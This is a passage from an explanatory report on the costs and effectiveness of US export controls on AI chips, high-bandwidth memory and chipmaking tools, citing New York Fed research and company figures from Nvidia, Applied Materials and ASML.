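Smuggled AI chips also cost roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. This premium is good evidence that the controls make chips scarcer, since buyers would not pay it if they could easily get them elsewhere. But it matters much more to a company training AI models on thousands of chips than to an army buying a $5 component for a missile. Russia can also use ordinary chips from many manufacturers, whereas China has no good substitute for Nvidia's best.

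### What suppliers lost

The main study of costs is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls, and estimated that the suppliers lost $130 billion in market value. Their profitability, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

Studies of this kind compare the change in a company's share price with the change expected from movements in the rest of the market. Suppose a supplier is worth $40 billion, and its shares fall 2% after an announcement while similar companies' shares rise 0.5%. The abnormal loss is 2.5%, or $1 billion. The total of such losses reflects what investors expected at the time. It does not measure the sales the companies later lost, and it leaves out gains to foreign competitors.

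The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the government had not targeted. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds* adds that the suppliers took on fewer new Chinese customers because they feared these customers would pass technology to restricted companies. This is the best systematic evidence of overcompliance, which otherwise shows up mainly in individual cases such as ASML's pause in 2022. Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that the suppliers moved their supply chains home or to friendly countries.

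The main worry in a 2025 revision of the paper, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, is that controls meant to protect America's lead in technology take money from the companies that maintain it. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a later paper on mutual funds by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that some of the loss spread to ordinary investors, because funds that held the affected shares had lower and less stable returns.

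Nvidia's experience suggests that a supplier can lose a large market and still grow quickly. After the April 2025 restriction, it wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on H20 stock and purchase commitments, and Huang estimated that the Chinese market it was missing was worth about $50 billion a year. But its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*. Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China in its forecast for the next quarter.

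The $50 billion figure also overstates the loss. In late 2025 Nvidia's customers wanted more chips than it could supply, so many of the chips it could not sell in China went to other buyers. Nvidia's research spending rose from about $7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to about $13 billion two years later. It might have spent more with Chinese revenue, but there is little sign so far that the controls have slowed its research.

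Toolmakers may have more to lose, because the controls are meant to last for years and Chinese factories have been some of their largest customers. Applied Materials expected the Affiliates Rule to cost it about $600 million in fiscal year 2026, before BIS suspended the rule. ASML's sales to China, by contrast, rose from about €3 billion in 2022 to about €10 billion in 2024, as Chinese companies stockpiled machines they were still allowed to buy. They bought some of these machines earlier than they otherwise would have, so sales figures from these years probably understate the eventual loss.

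### The measures with the best evidence

The strongest evidence that the controls work is for those on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking equipment. They limit what Chinese factories can make, as shown by the slower memory in Huawei's 950PR and the lower density of SMIC's chips. Huawei remains far behind Nvidia even under generous assumptions about smuggled memory.

The evidence on whether controls on finished AI chips work is mixed. High resale prices suggest that the controls make the chips scarcer, but about a third of the computing power in China may have arrived illegally, and rentals abroad may have provided more computing power than smuggling did. The November 2026 rule on remote access could reduce those rentals, but it is too new for any data on its effects.

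The New York Fed research on the Entity List shows clearly that suppliers abandon customers, but it is much weaker evidence that those customers then go without the goods. Similarly, foreign banks reacted quickly to the threats in the Russia order, but the traders they refused often found another way to pay.

Huawei's AI chip output in 2027 will be a good test of the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By then the stockpile should be gone, and under Epoch AI's model, Chinese HBM alone would support fewer than a million H100-equivalents a year. If Huawei makes many more, either CXMT has expanded faster than analysts expected or much more foreign HBM is reaching China despite the controls.
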